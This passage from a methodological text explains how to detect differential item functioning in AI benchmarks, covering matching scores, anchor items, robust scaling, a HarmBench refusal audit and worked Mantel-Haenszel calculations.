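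When DIF analysis flags an item in a comparison between developers, the flag is weak evidence about the cause, because developers differ in training data, tokenizer, fine-tuning and refusal policy. For example, some HarmBench items ask for copyrighted text. An AI model can pass such an item because its developer trained it to decline or because it never memorized the text, and a comparison between developers cannot separate these explanations.

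The models within each group also vary. OpenAI's 21 AI models run from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and include reasoning models and two with open weights. Anthropic's 11 entries cover only nine distinct models, because Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each appear twice, with and without extended thinking. Models from one developer also share training pipelines, which may inflate the apparent DIF between developers, according to the study. Large pools also contain duplicates and related models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) used 1,000 open models from a public leaderboard and found only 869 distinct ones, from 50 combinations of base family and size.

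Comparisons are more informative when the groups differ in as few ways as possible. If the evaluator thinks instruction tuning creates the preference for option A, the natural comparison is between base models and their tuned versions. Each pair shares a tokenizer and pretraining data, so these can't explain a difference between the groups.

### Comparing two versions of each item

The evaluator can also give the same AI models each question twice, once with the correct answer at A and once with it at C. The versions then replace the groups, and each AI model is matched with itself. This works even when developers do not differ. If $N$ is 0.8 for all of them, comparing developers shows no difference, but comparing versions shows the full 0.8. Opposite preferences can still cancel out in the average, but the evaluator can see them by checking each AI model's change separately.

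The comparison assumes that the two versions differ only in the suspected feature, which can be hard to arrange. Moving the correct answer from A to C changes both its place in the list and its letter. An AI model might tend to choose whichever option comes first, or whichever is labelled A. The experiments on GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 varied order and labels independently to separate these two effects.

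*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* applies the idea to translations, and *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 University of Washington dissertation, applies it to prompt formats. The dissertation uses *DOVE*, a large public dataset by Habba, Arviv and colleagues of AI models' answers to the same questions under many prompt formats.

DIF is the difference between versions that remains on an item after adjusting for ability. Suppose an evaluator rewrites every question so that its data appear in a table, and this lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5 on most items and by 1.5 on one. A DIF analysis treats the general loss of 0.5 as lower ability in the table version, so only the one unusual item has DIF, of 1.0. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares AI models' answers to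 the same items in Chinese and English, but does not treat the differences as conventional DIF because it does not adjust for an underlying trait.

However, the DIF analysis subtracts the general loss of 0.5, which is the main finding for someone who suspects that table formatting is a spurious feature, so the evaluator should report both the average change and the items that depart from it. Whether the average change reflects harder questions or a less capable test-taker is partly a matter of definition. The dissertation on prompt formats treats formats as changing both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-taker.

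### Comparing AI models with people

In this comparison, people are usually the reference group and AI models the focal group. For example, *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, compared students with six chatbots. The comparison is most useful for setting AI scores beside human ones, as OpenAI did when it reported GPT-4's results on professional and academic exams.

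In the invented example, the DIF of 0.2 understates how much position helps the AI models, because the people they are compared with gain 0.3 from having the answer at A. It also hides that the A items favour X's models over people by 0.5 but favour people over Y's models by 0.1.

The larger assumption is that the test measures the same construct in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that this needs evidence, because test developers calibrate human tests on a particular human population. The paper compares using these tests on AI to giving sixth-graders an undergraduate mathematics exam. Differences in the children's scores might mostly reflect who could look up answers on a phone without being caught.

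They write the score on item $i$ as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the trait, $\alpha_i$ a constant, $\lambda_i$ how strongly the item depends on the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ noise. If a few items have a different $\alpha_i$ for AI models, DIF analysis can find them by comparison with the rest. If $\lambda_i$ differs on most items, equal totals no longer mean equal amounts of the trait, and there is nothing sound to match on.

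Personality tests often balance statements such as "I am outgoing" with reversed ones such as "I am quiet". An AI model that strongly agrees with everything scores 5 on half the items and 1 on the other half, averaging 3. Human averages on the test that Sühr and colleagues discuss range from 2.89 to 3.66, depending on the trait, so an analyst who matched on totals would pair this model with a moderately outgoing person.

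This failure is less likely on ability tests because they have right answers. But Lalor and colleagues found weak agreement between item difficulties for people and for neural networks, which is a reason to check the assumption on ability tests too.

### Coding the items for the feature

A comparison between developers produces a list of flagged items without an explanation. To test whether answer position is the explanation, the evaluator codes every item for it and adds a term to the response model:

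$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_i - b_j + \beta\,x_j g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 for X's models and 0 for Y's, and $\beta$ is how much more X's models gain from having the answer at A. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.6.

Comparing groups of items is more precise than testing items one by one. With 50 AI models per developer, the standard error of the difference on a single item is at least 0.4, so item-by-item tests would miss most differences of 0.6. With 100 A items and 300 others, the standard error of $\beta$ could fall to about 0.05 if errors on different items were independent. The errors won't be entirely independent, but the gain in precision is still large.

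The product of $x_j$ and $g_i$ matters because a feature can predict how difficult items are without affecting one group more than another. Paquin and Jain coded 14,042 MMLU items for nine features of the question text, such as the proportion of words that are names of people, places and the like. They tested whether each feature predicted difficulty differently in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) than in other subjects. Items with a higher proportion of names tended to be more difficult in STEM, but not in other subjects.

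They compared groups of items, and the same AI models answered all of them. The result therefore helps explain what makes MMLU questions hard, but it does not show that names affect some AI models more than others. To look for that kind of difference between models, they ran a separate DIF analysis across architecture families.

Coding also cannot show that a feature is spurious. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF between groups of students from the wording of 42,180 school test items. Many of the words linked to DIF came from topics that the test designers had deliberately included.

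It also can't rule out a coincidence between features. If the writers of a benchmark happened to put the answer at A more often in its chemistry questions, and X's models were good at chemistry, $\beta$ would be positive even if they had no preference for A. Combining two of the comparisons, by giving both developers' models both versions of every item, solves this problem. X's models gain 0.8 when the answer moves to A, and Y's gain 0.2. Chemistry can't explain the difference, because the subject matter is the same in both versions.

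### Writing the hypothesis down first

Trying every grouping available in a public response matrix is tempting but can produce many false flags. Testing 500 items under ten groupings takes 5,000 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold, about 250 of them will produce flags even if there is no DIF. Some of the flagged items will have something in common, and it will be easy to think of a reason why. Such a sweep is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, provided the analyst then tests them on other items or other AI models.

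A hypothesis stated in advance should be able to fail. "X's models will do better than equally able models from Y when the answer is A, and no better when it is B, C or D" could easily fail, whereas "Some items will favour one developer" is almost certain to hold. Sühr and colleagues apply the same standard to claims about AI models' traits, following the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted theories "subjected to grave danger" by experiments.

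Even groups fixed in advance can differ by chance, so a gap between them needs to be tested. Paquin and Jain took their division between STEM and other subjects from MMLU's designers, so they could not have chosen it to suit their results. Their text features explained about 7% of the variation in difficulty among STEM questions and 4% among the rest. But when they compared this gap with the gaps between arbitrary groupings of subjects, the p-value was 0.08, so they did not base their claim on that difference.

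The number of features that behaved differently in the two parts of MMLU also depended on the statistics. It was five of the nine when they treated items as independent, and only one or two when they allowed for the similarity of items within a subject. An analyst who is free to choose between these methods after seeing the results can choose the conclusion. Before looking at the data, it is therefore worth writing down:

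- the construct, and why the suspected feature is not part of it
- a rule for coding the feature that someone who has not seen the results could apply
- the groups, their minimum size, and what to do with awkward cases, such as one AI model listed with and without extended thinking
- the evidence that the groups differ in sensitivity to the feature
- the direction of the expected difference, the smallest size that would matter, and the items that should show none
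- the matching score, the statistical test and the threshold for a flag
- which items and AI models to treat as independent

If the data are public, nobody can verify that the analyst wrote the list before looking at them. Repeating the test on AI models released afterwards is a more convincing check.

### Whether AI models have natural groups

A sceptic could object that this method depends on groups that do not really exist. A student's first language is a fact independent of the exam, but AI developers fine-tune one another's models, merge them and train on their outputs, so an analyst can sort the results in any number of ways.

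*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives an example that supports the sceptic. OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B and Smaug Llama-3-70B are both derived from Meta's Llama 3. Their totals on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761. But one is better at ordering adjectives and the other at a logical deduction task, and their relative performance also depends on which answer is correct. Grouping by base model would put the two in the same group and hide these differences.

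The study does not use groups. Its response model places 1,348 AI models and the benchmark's items on a shared map. For a given overall performance and item difficulty, an AI model is more likely to pass items closer to it on the map. This is a good way to explore a benchmark without a hypothesis, but someone still has to interpret the map afterwards, with the same risk of making up an explanation to fit the data.

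DIF analysis needs groups that are fixed independently of the answers under test and that differ in sensitivity to the feature. Contrary to the objection, they do not have to be natural kinds. Demographic groups are often stand-ins too. For example, the experts explained Czech women's advantage on the question about childhood illnesses by time spent with children, which varies a great deal among women and among men.

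AI models have an advantage over students here, because an evaluator can measure a model's sensitivity to the suspected feature directly or change it by further training. The evaluator can also repeat a question with the options shuffled in a new session, where the model, unlike a student, won't remember the first attempt.

The sceptic is right about generalization. A testing agency can draw a random sample of a country's students and learn something about the rest. But the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the HarmBench study were those with complete results on a public leaderboard. The DIF between the two groups describes those 32 entries, and the developers' next models may not show it.

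## Matching AI models on ability

DIF analysis compares AI models of equal ability. Analysts can't observe ability directly, so they have to estimate it, usually from the same benchmark they are checking for DIF. If some of its items favour one group of models, those items also inflate that group's estimated ability, and the analysts then compare models that are not equally able. Psychometricians have discussed this circularity since at least the early 1980s. Their ways of managing it all depend on an assumption about which items, or how many, are free of DIF.

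### Four matching scores

The simplest matching score is the total score, the number of items that an AI model passes. Under the Rasch response model, the total contains all the information about ability in the responses. As Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in their review *Differential Item Functioning*, this means that if no item has DIF, AI models with the same total have the same chance of passing any given item, however much their groups differ in ability. This is not guaranteed under the two-parameter response model, because two AI models can reach the same total by passing items of different discrimination. A difference in ability between the groups can then look like DIF, although the error becomes small on a long benchmark, where the total measures ability precisely.

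The rest score is the total without the item under test, which keeps the item from influencing its own comparison. Excluding the item matters on a test of five items but makes hardly any difference on a benchmark of 500. Matching on the rest score also loses the Rasch guarantee. Suppose that proprietary models are stronger on average. Among AI models that pass half of the other items, the proprietary ones are more likely to be strong models that did unusually badly. They will therefore do slightly better on the remaining item, even without DIF.

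An IRT ability estimate gives more weight to discriminating items and can put AI models on one scale even if they answered different items. But analysts usually get this estimate by fitting one curve per item to all the AI models together, which assumes that no item has DIF.

All three scores have this circularity. *Item Response Theory* (2021) points out that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which usually matches on the total score, implicitly assumes that every item except the one being tested is free of DIF. Removing the tested item from the total does not help if the other items also have DIF.

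An outside measure, such as a score on another benchmark, avoids the circularity of matching AI models on a score that includes the items being tested. However, the other benchmark has to measure the same construct and must not be biased towards either group. If one developer's models were trained on the other benchmark's questions, their outside scores will be too high, and nearly every item on the benchmark under study will seem to favour the other developer's models. If the outside score is imprecise, matched models will still differ in ability.

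### How clean items can look worse than faulty ones

Suppose AI models from developers X and Y reason equally well and take a mathematics benchmark of 100 items, all with difficulty 0. Sixty items contain LaTeX. X's models read LaTeX better than Y's do, which raises the log-odds that X's models succeed on those items by 0.5. The other 40 items are in plain words and have no DIF.

Take one of X's models with ability 0. It has a 62% chance of passing each LaTeX item and a 50% chance on each plain one, so it passes about 57 items. One of Y's models needs an ability of 0.3 to pass 57. An analyst who matches on the total will therefore compare these two:

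| Items | X's model (ability 0) | Y's model (ability 0.3) | Apparent advantage for X (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with LaTeX | 62% | 57% | +0.2 |
| 40 in plain words | 50% | 57% | −0.3 |

The 40 clean items show larger shifts than the 60 faulty items, which contain LaTeX. An analyst who flags every shift larger than 0.25 will therefore flag all of the clean items and none of the faulty ones.

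This happens because X's models gain 0.5 on the 60 LaTeX items and nothing on the 40 plain ones, an average of 0.3 per item. Matching on the total score treats this average as ability and subtracts it from every item. The LaTeX items then show a gain of only 0.2, and the plain items show a loss of 0.3. Matching on a Rasch ability estimate gives the same result, because that estimate depends only on the total score.

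### Only relative difficulties can be compared

More data would not solve this problem. Write the Rasch response model with DIF as before, with $g_i$ equal to 1 for X's models and 0 for Y's. For any number $c$,

$$\theta_i - b_j + \delta_j g_i = (\theta_i + c\,g_i) - b_j + (\delta_j - c)\,g_i$$

X's models are all $c$ units more able on the right-hand side, and every item favours them by $c$ less. The two sides predict the same chance of success for any given AI model and item, so no response matrix of any size can show which side is correct.

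To choose a value of $c$, the analyst needs an assumption from outside the data. The usual one is that certain items, the anchor items, have no DIF. Three possible choices for the LaTeX benchmark give very different accounts of the same responses:

| Assumption used to fix the scale | Estimated lead of X in ability | DIF on 60 LaTeX items | DIF on 40 plain items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain items have no DIF | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
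| DIF averages zero over all items | 0.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| The LaTeX items have no DIF | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In every row, the LaTeX items favour X by 0.5 more than the plain items do. This difference does not depend on $c$, because $c$ cancels when one item's DIF is subtracted from another's. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, conclude that DIF is a property of pairs of items. They test whether the difference in difficulty between two items is the same in both groups.

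Bechger and Maris argue that "DIF items are a minority" is an opinion that no response data can confirm or refute. In their smallest example, items 2 and 3 stay 0.5 units apart in both groups, while item 1 moves by 1.5 relative to both. Most people would say that item 1 has DIF because it is outnumbered, but that reasoning would make an item's DIF depend on which other items are in the test. A LaTeX item would have DIF on a benchmark that is mostly in plain words, but not on one that is mostly LaTeX.

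They show the effect on real data from 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers, of whom 1,257 had a vocational education and 1,511 had come straight from secondary school. Three standard methods found DIF in the same four of six items. When the researchers removed two of the four, the methods no longer found DIF in the other two, but did find it in an item they had not flagged before. In the pairwise comparison, the six items formed three clusters, of one, two and three items, and distances in difficulty seemed stable within each cluster but not between them. The results changed because removing one cluster changed the average against which the methods compared the remaining items.

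In another example, they examined a surface feature, test format, by comparing 424 twelve-year-olds who took 15 items of an intelligence test on a computer with 572 who took them on paper. The items looked the same in both formats, yet their relative difficulties differed (p < 0.0001), and the items again seemed to form three clusters. A conventional method flagged seven items, but many of those seven had kept the same difficulty relative to one another. The children were convenience samples, so the groups may have differed in more than format.

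The pairwise view does not much restrict a search for spurious features. An analyst can code every item for LaTeX and compare the items that use it with the rest. This comparison needs no anchor, because it estimates the 0.5 that is the same in every row of the table. It cannot show whether LaTeX helps X's models or something about plain wording helps Y's. To settle that, or to identify individual faulty items, the analyst still has to fix the scale.

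### Purification and anchor items

Purification tries to clean the matching score step by step:

1. Match the AI models on all the items and test each item for DIF.
2. Remove the flagged items from the matching score.
3. Match the AI models again on the remaining items and retest every item, including those removed.
4. Repeat until the list of flagged items stops changing.

This works if the first round mostly finds the right items. If only 40 of the 100 items contained LaTeX, the first round would show shifts of +0.3 on those and −0.2 on the plain ones. A threshold of 0.25 would remove the LaTeX items, and the second round would show their true DIF of 0.5. With 60 LaTeX items, the same threshold removes the 40 plain items instead. The LaTeX items then define the scale and appear to have no DIF, so the procedure stops with the wrong items removed. Wallin and Huang note that a stable list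 does not show that the remaining items are free of DIF.

*Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2024) cites earlier research in which purification produced too many false flags once about a quarter of the items favoured the same group. On benchmarks, too few flags are also a problem. With only 50 AI models per developer, the first round would miss most shifts of 0.2 or 0.3, so purification would leave the contaminated score almost unchanged.

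The alternative is to match only on a chosen set of anchor items. A short anchor set is easier to keep free of items with differential item functioning, but it measures the gap in ability less precisely. With 50 AI models per developer, comparing an item with a single anchor gives a standard error of at least 0.57. With 16 anchors, the standard error falls to about 0.41. Adding more anchors barely reduces it further because most of the remaining error comes from the item under test.

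Analysts often use the data to choose the anchors, for example by running a preliminary DIF analysis and keeping the items with the smallest shifts. In the 60-item example, this selects LaTeX items. It also makes the results of later tests look more certain than they are, because the usual formulas treat the anchors as fixed in advance.

An AI evaluator who suspects a particular feature can do better by choosing anchors by content before seeing the results. Here the anchors would be items in plain words. This assumes that plain items do not favour either developer for some other reason. That assumption is debatable, but people can examine it by reading the items, and it does not require most items to be clean.

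### Robust scaling

Other methods look for the value of $c$ that gives the simplest pattern of DIF. One method minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF over all items. Under the Rasch response model, the minimizing value is the median of the items' DIF, which is 0 if 40 of the 100 items favour X by 0.5. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) builds confidence intervals and tests on this principle. *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) uses the Gini index, a measure of inequality, to find a value of $c$ for which a few items have most of the DIF.

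Halpin's robust scaling treats items with DIF as outliers. The version for differences in difficulty works as follows:

1. Fit the response model separately in each group.
2. For each item, calculate how large the gap in ability between the groups would have to be if that item had no DIF. On the LaTeX benchmark, this is 0.5 for each LaTeX item and 0 for each plain one, apart from sampling error.
3. Start from a typical value, such as the median of these estimates.
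4. Give each item a weight that falls with its distance from the current value, relative to its sampling error. An item halfway to the cutoff counts for 56%, and one beyond it counts for nothing.
5. Recalculate the weighted gap and repeat until it settles. Flag the items with zero weight.

The analyst sets the cutoff so that an item without DIF has, for example, a 5% chance of getting a flag.

Halpin tested the method in simulations with 16 items and 500 people per group. All the faulty items favoured the same group by 0.5 units of difficulty. The false-flag rate stayed near the intended level until about seven items were faulty. But three other methods, two of them with purification, got steadily worse as more items were faulty.

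No method of this kind can be relied on once half the items have DIF. If exactly half the items favour X by 0.5, it is equally simple to say that the other half favour Y by 0.5. If more than half favour X, a method that looks for the majority treats those items as the ones without DIF. On the benchmark with 60 LaTeX items, it would report no DIF in those items and −0.5 in every plain item, which is further from the truth than the result from averaging.

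The following table assumes enough AI models to ignore sampling error and, for purification, a threshold of 0.25.

| Method | What it assumes | 40 LaTeX items | 60 LaTeX items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match on all items | DIF cancels out on average | Every shift wrong by 0.2 | Every shift wrong by 0.3 |
| Purification | The items that look worst at first are the faulty ones | Finds the LaTeX items | Flags the plain items |
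| Plain items as anchors | None of the anchors has DIF | Finds the LaTeX items | Finds the LaTeX items |
| Median or robust scaling | Fewer than half the items share the same DIF | Finds the LaTeX items | Flags the plain items |

DIF in mixed directions is less dangerous. Halpin applied robust scaling to ten questions from a UNICEF survey of child development, answered by the carers of 412 children in Fiji and 978 in Vietnam. It flagged more than half of the questions (six) for differences in difficulty, but some favoured one country and some the other, and there was still a single best value for the gap between the countries. When he tested difficulty and discrimination together, three questions remained unflagged. A more conventional test with purification flagged all ten.

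However, Halpin considers robust scaling most suitable for groups of at least 350, and few pools of AI models are that large. His software package for the method, *robustDIF* (2026), accepts results from the R package mirt. Users can also enter parameter estimates from other programs, which helps with benchmarks that mirt cannot handle.

The same calculation can show whether DIF matters for the overall comparison. *Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (Halpin, 2024) proposes estimating the gap in ability twice, once weighting all items equally and once giving less weight to those with DIF. On the benchmark with 40 LaTeX items, X is ahead by 0.2 in the first estimate, and the developers are level in the second. Someone interested only in whether X's models reason better can conclude that the apparent lead comes from the items with DIF.

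Nobody can verify the assumptions from the responses, so Wallin and Huang recommend repeating the analysis with different anchors and matching scores. An item flagged under several reasonable choices is a better candidate for review than one flagged under only one. Agreement doesn't prove that the flags are correct, though, because purification and robust scaling both fail in the same direction on the benchmark with 60 LaTeX items.

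### When a benchmark measures more than one ability

So far, the benchmark has measured one ability, and everything else that affected the results has been spurious. But many benchmarks deliberately measure several abilities, like Zieky's algebra test with a few geometry questions. Suppose 90 items test algebra and ten test geometry. X's and Y's models are equally good at algebra, but X's are better at geometry by one unit. Matching the models on all the items treats X's average lead of 0.1 units as a difference in general ability. The geometry items then seem to favour X by 0.9 units, and the algebra items seem to favour Y by 0.1.

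No item here is faulty. An AI model's chance of success depends only on its algebra and geometry abilities, whichever developer made it. But the analyst has matched on one number $S$, and AI models with the same $S$ can have different mixtures of the two abilities. Wallin and Huang write the chance of success in group $g$ as an average over those mixtures:

$$P(X_{ij}=1 \mid S=s, g) = \int P(X_{ij}=1 \mid \boldsymbol\theta)\, f(\boldsymbol\theta \mid s, g)\, d\boldsymbol\theta$$

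Here $\boldsymbol\theta$ is the list of an AI model's abilities, and $f$ describes how common each combination of abilities is among the models in group $g$ with score $s$. The first factor is the same for both groups, but the second is not, so the averages differ.

The apparent DIF also depends on the composition of the benchmark. With 50 items of each kind, the geometry items would seem to favour X and the algebra items Y, each by 0.5, even though the AI models and their abilities have not changed.

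Analysts should therefore check how many abilities a benchmark measures before matching models on a single score. In its textbook, Stanford AIMS Lab recommends parallel analysis, which looks for patterns in the correlations between items. If one ability explains the results, there should be one strong pattern. The analyst measures each pattern's strength by its eigenvalue and keeps only those stronger than the patterns in random data with the same number of models and items. If several remain, the lab advises reporting a separate score for each ability or revising the benchmark.

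Separate scores remove the apparent DIF in the example. When AI models from X and Y are matched on geometry items alone, they have the same chance of passing each geometry item. But separate scores would also remove the DIF if the ten items tested algebra in LaTeX. The analyst would then be matching AI models on a score that includes how well they read LaTeX, and the spurious feature would remain. The numbers are identical in the two cases, so the analyst has to judge whether the ability that sets the ten items apart, geometry or reading LaTeX, is part of the construct.

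### The HarmBench audit

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* shows how much the choice of score can matter in practice. The researchers used 81 AI models' HarmBench results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Two AI judges had graded each response on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top grade. They analysed 398 items, of which 199 ask directly for harmful help, 99 place the request in a longer context and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

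They first tested whether a single tendency to refuse explains the results. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted response models to the rest and measured how well these predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five random divisions of the data. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the response model gave to the actual response. Lower is better, and a model that gives every outcome a probability of 50% scores 0.693.

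| Response model | Abilities | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | One | 0.470 |
| One-parameter | One | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter | One | 0.322 |
| One-parameter | Three, one for each item type | 0.263 |
| Two-parameter | Three, one for each item type | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter | Seven, one for each topic | 0.255 |

Giving each AI model a separate ability for each of the three item types clearly predicts better than giving it a single ability. The abilities on direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79, while the copyright ability correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. This makes sense if passing a copyright item often depends on what an AI model memorized. Copyright items don't explain the whole improvement, since two abilities still predicted slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293) when the researchers left those items out.

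They then tested for DIF between 21 AI models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability, compared the two developers' models within each band, and combined the results with the Mantel-Haenszel formula. To set a threshold, they simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF and recorded the largest difference in each. They flagged an item only if its difference was larger than the 95th percentile of those recorded differences.

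Matching on a single ability score flagged 13 items. Matching on separate scores for the three item types left only one flag, on a contextual item, and matching on seven topic scores gave two, both on items about cybercrime.

Three bands are a coarse way to group 32 AI models by ability. Each band contains on average about seven models from OpenAI and fewer than four from Anthropic, and models in the same band can still differ in ability. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with logistic regression, which uses the ability estimates directly. It flagged 17 items with the single score, two with the three scores and five with the seven, so the bands do not explain the fall in flagged items.

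### Why the flags disappeared

The researchers suggest that the single score created many of the flags by combining different behaviours, as in the algebra and geometry example. They add that the result is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. Their figures give three reasons for caution.

First, the fall from 13 to one depends on a strict threshold, designed to keep the chance of even one false flag in each analysis at about 5%. The researchers also report results for a looser threshold, which each item without DIF has a 5% chance of exceeding:

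| Items | Flags with the single score | Flags with separate scores | Expected without DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (199) | – | 27 | 10 |
| Contextual requests (99) | – | 16 | 5 |
| Copyright (100) | – | 7 | 5 |
| All (398) | 94 | 50 | 20 |

Separate scoring roughly halves the number of flags, but more than twice as many remain as would be expected by chance. Only the copyright items have close to the expected number of flags. Because the same 32 AI models answered every item, the counts could differ a fair amount from the expected numbers by luck. Still, separate scoring seems to have weakened the differences between the developers without removing them.

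Second, the narrower scores may have absorbed real differences between the developers, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose that Anthropic had trained its models to be especially wary of requests in long contexts, and that this raised their log-odds of passing each of the 99 contextual items by 0.5. Under a single score, those items would seem to favour Anthropic by almost 0.4. Under a separate contextual score, the models' contextual ability would be 0.5 higher and no item would show DIF, because the same difference between developers would now count as impact.

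An analyst could look for this by comparing the developers' average scores on the three item types. If Anthropic's lead were much larger on contextual items than on direct ones, the contextual score would have absorbed the difference. The analyst could also match the AI models on their responses to direct requests and then test the contextual items. This would reveal the difference, but not whether wariness of long contexts is part of the construct.

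Third, the single score may have come from a poor fit. With one ability, the two-parameter response model predicted new data much worse than the one-parameter version (0.470 against 0.330). It also did worse on the responses used for fitting, so overfitting does not explain the gap. The log-loss on those responses, calculated from the AIC reported in the audit, is about 0.47 for the two-parameter model and 0.31 for the one-parameter version. The one-parameter version is the special case of the two-parameter model in which all items have the same discrimination, so a well-fitted two-parameter model should do at least as well on those responses. The software therefore probably failed to find good estimates. The researchers used py-irt, which did poorly in Qu and colleagues' simulations.

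The researchers do not specify which fit supplied the single score. It was probably the two-parameter response model, which they chose as their main one. If so, comparing one score with three also compares a bad fit with a good one. Poor ability estimates put AI models of unequal ability in the same band, which can create flags or hide them. The threshold is doubtful too, because the simulated matrices came from the fitted response model.

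The evidence that HarmBench measures more than one ability does not depend on this fit, since moving from one ability to three also improves the one-parameter response model, from 0.330 to 0.263. The count of 13 flags, however, was based on the single score. Anyone with the public data could repeat the analysis, matching models on the one-parameter ability estimate or on the number of items passed. If most of the 13 flags disappeared, the poor fit probably caused them. If they remained, the researchers' explanation would be stronger, but the narrower scores might still have absorbed a real difference between the developers, and the analyst would have to rule that out.

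## Computing DIF for each item

After matching the AI models, the analyst tests each item for a remaining difference between the groups. The tests differ in how they use ability, which kinds of DIF they detect and how many AI models they need. One invented item, answered by 120 AI models, is enough to compare most of the tests.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts the AI models into bands of similar ability and counts passes and failures in each band $k$:

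| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | $A_k$ | $B_k$ |
| Focal group | $C_k$ | $D_k$ |

The reference group's odds of passing are $A_k/B_k$ and the focal group's are $C_k/D_k$. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio, which is 1 if the groups do equally well. With $N_k$ AI models in band $k$, the common odds ratio for all the bands is

$$\alpha_{MH} = \frac{\sum_k A_kD_k/N_k}{\sum_k B_kC_k/N_k}$$

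Suppose there are three bands, each with 20 AI models from the reference group and 20 from the focal group. Across the bands, 6, 12 and 17 reference models pass the item, compared with 3, 8 and 14 focal models.

| Band | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ | $AD/N$ | $BC/N$ | Expected $A$ | Variance of $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 14 | 3 | 17 | 2.55 | 1.05 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| Middle | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 3.60 | 1.60 | 10.0 | 2.56 |
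| High | 17 | 3 | 14 | 6 | 2.55 | 1.05 | 15.5 | 1.79 |
| Sum | 35 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 8.70 | 3.70 | 30.0 | 6.14 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide 8.70 by 3.70. The common odds ratio is 2.35, so at equal ability the reference group has 2.35 times the focal group's odds of passing.
2. Convert this to the delta scale used by ETS, $\Delta_{MH} = -2.35\ln\alpha_{MH}$, which gives about −2.0. A negative value means that the item is harder for the focal group. (The constant matches this item's odds ratio only by coincidence.)
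3. Work out how many reference models would pass if there were no DIF. In the low band, nine models pass in all and half the models belong to the reference group, so the expected number is 4.5. The total over the three bands is 30, but 35 actually pass.
4. Compare the difference with its variance. If $n_{Rk}$ and $n_{Fk}$ are the group sizes in a band, and $m_{1k}$ and $m_{0k}$ its passes and failures,

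$$\text{Var}(A_k)=\frac{n_{Rk}\,n_{Fk}\,m_{1k}\,m_{0k}}{N_k^2(N_k-1)}, \qquad \chi^2_{MH} = \frac{\left(\left|\sum_k A_k-\sum_k E(A_k)\right|-0.5\right)^2}{\sum_k \text{Var}(A_k)} = \frac{4.5^2}{6.14} = 3.30$$

With one degree of freedom, the p-value is about 0.07. The estimated effect is large, but 120 AI models do not establish it.

Subtracting 0.5 is a continuity correction. Magis, Béland and colleagues (2010), in *A general framework and an R package*, recommend it especially for small counts, and give expected counts below five as a guide. The low band has expected counts of 4.5. Without the correction, the statistic is 4.07 and p is 0.04, so whether this item is significant at the usual 5% level depends on the correction.

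The standard error shows the uncertainty more directly. With $R = \sum_k A_kD_k/N_k$ and $\alpha$ short for $\alpha_{MH}$, the usual formula is

$$\text{Var}(\ln\alpha) = \frac{1}{2R^2}\sum_k \frac{(A_kD_k+\alpha B_kC_k)\,\big(A_k+D_k+\alpha(B_k+C_k)\big)}{N_k^2}$$

This gives a standard error of 0.42 for the log odds ratio and 1.0 for delta. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.03 to 5.4, which ranges from almost no DIF to a very large amount.

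The Mantel-Haenszel test is a sensible first choice for a small pool of models because it does not require fitting a curve for each group. *Performance differences with and without differential item functioning*, a study of a Saudi postgraduate admission test, lists the conditions under which the method works best with small samples: few items have DIF, the DIF is large, and the groups have the same average ability. Groups of AI models often do not meet the last condition.

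When the two groups differ in ability overall, they can also differ within a band. If the reference models in each band are on average 0.3 units more able than the focal models, a clean item would show a delta of about −0.7 under the Rasch response model. Narrower bands reduce this error but waste data, since a band with models from only one group adds nothing to either sum in the odds ratio. On a 500-item benchmark with 100 AI models, few models share an exact total, so matching on exact totals would discard most of the pool.

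If every focal model passes an item and some reference models fail it, the odds ratio is 0 and delta is infinite. In that case, the analyst should report the counts instead.

The direction of an item's DIF is easy to misread, so it is worth checking against the pass rates in each band. Briggs says in one place that ratios above 1 favour the focal group, and in another that they favour the reference group. The second description fits the data.

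### Logistic regression

Logistic regression uses the matching score itself instead of sorting AI models into bands. For one item, the full equation is

$$\ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i} = \beta_0+\beta_1S_i+\beta_2g_i+\beta_3S_ig_i$$

$S_i$ is the matching score of AI model $i$, and $g_i$ is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group. $\beta_2$ shifts the focal group's curve and represents uniform DIF. $\beta_3$ changes its slope and represents non-uniform DIF.

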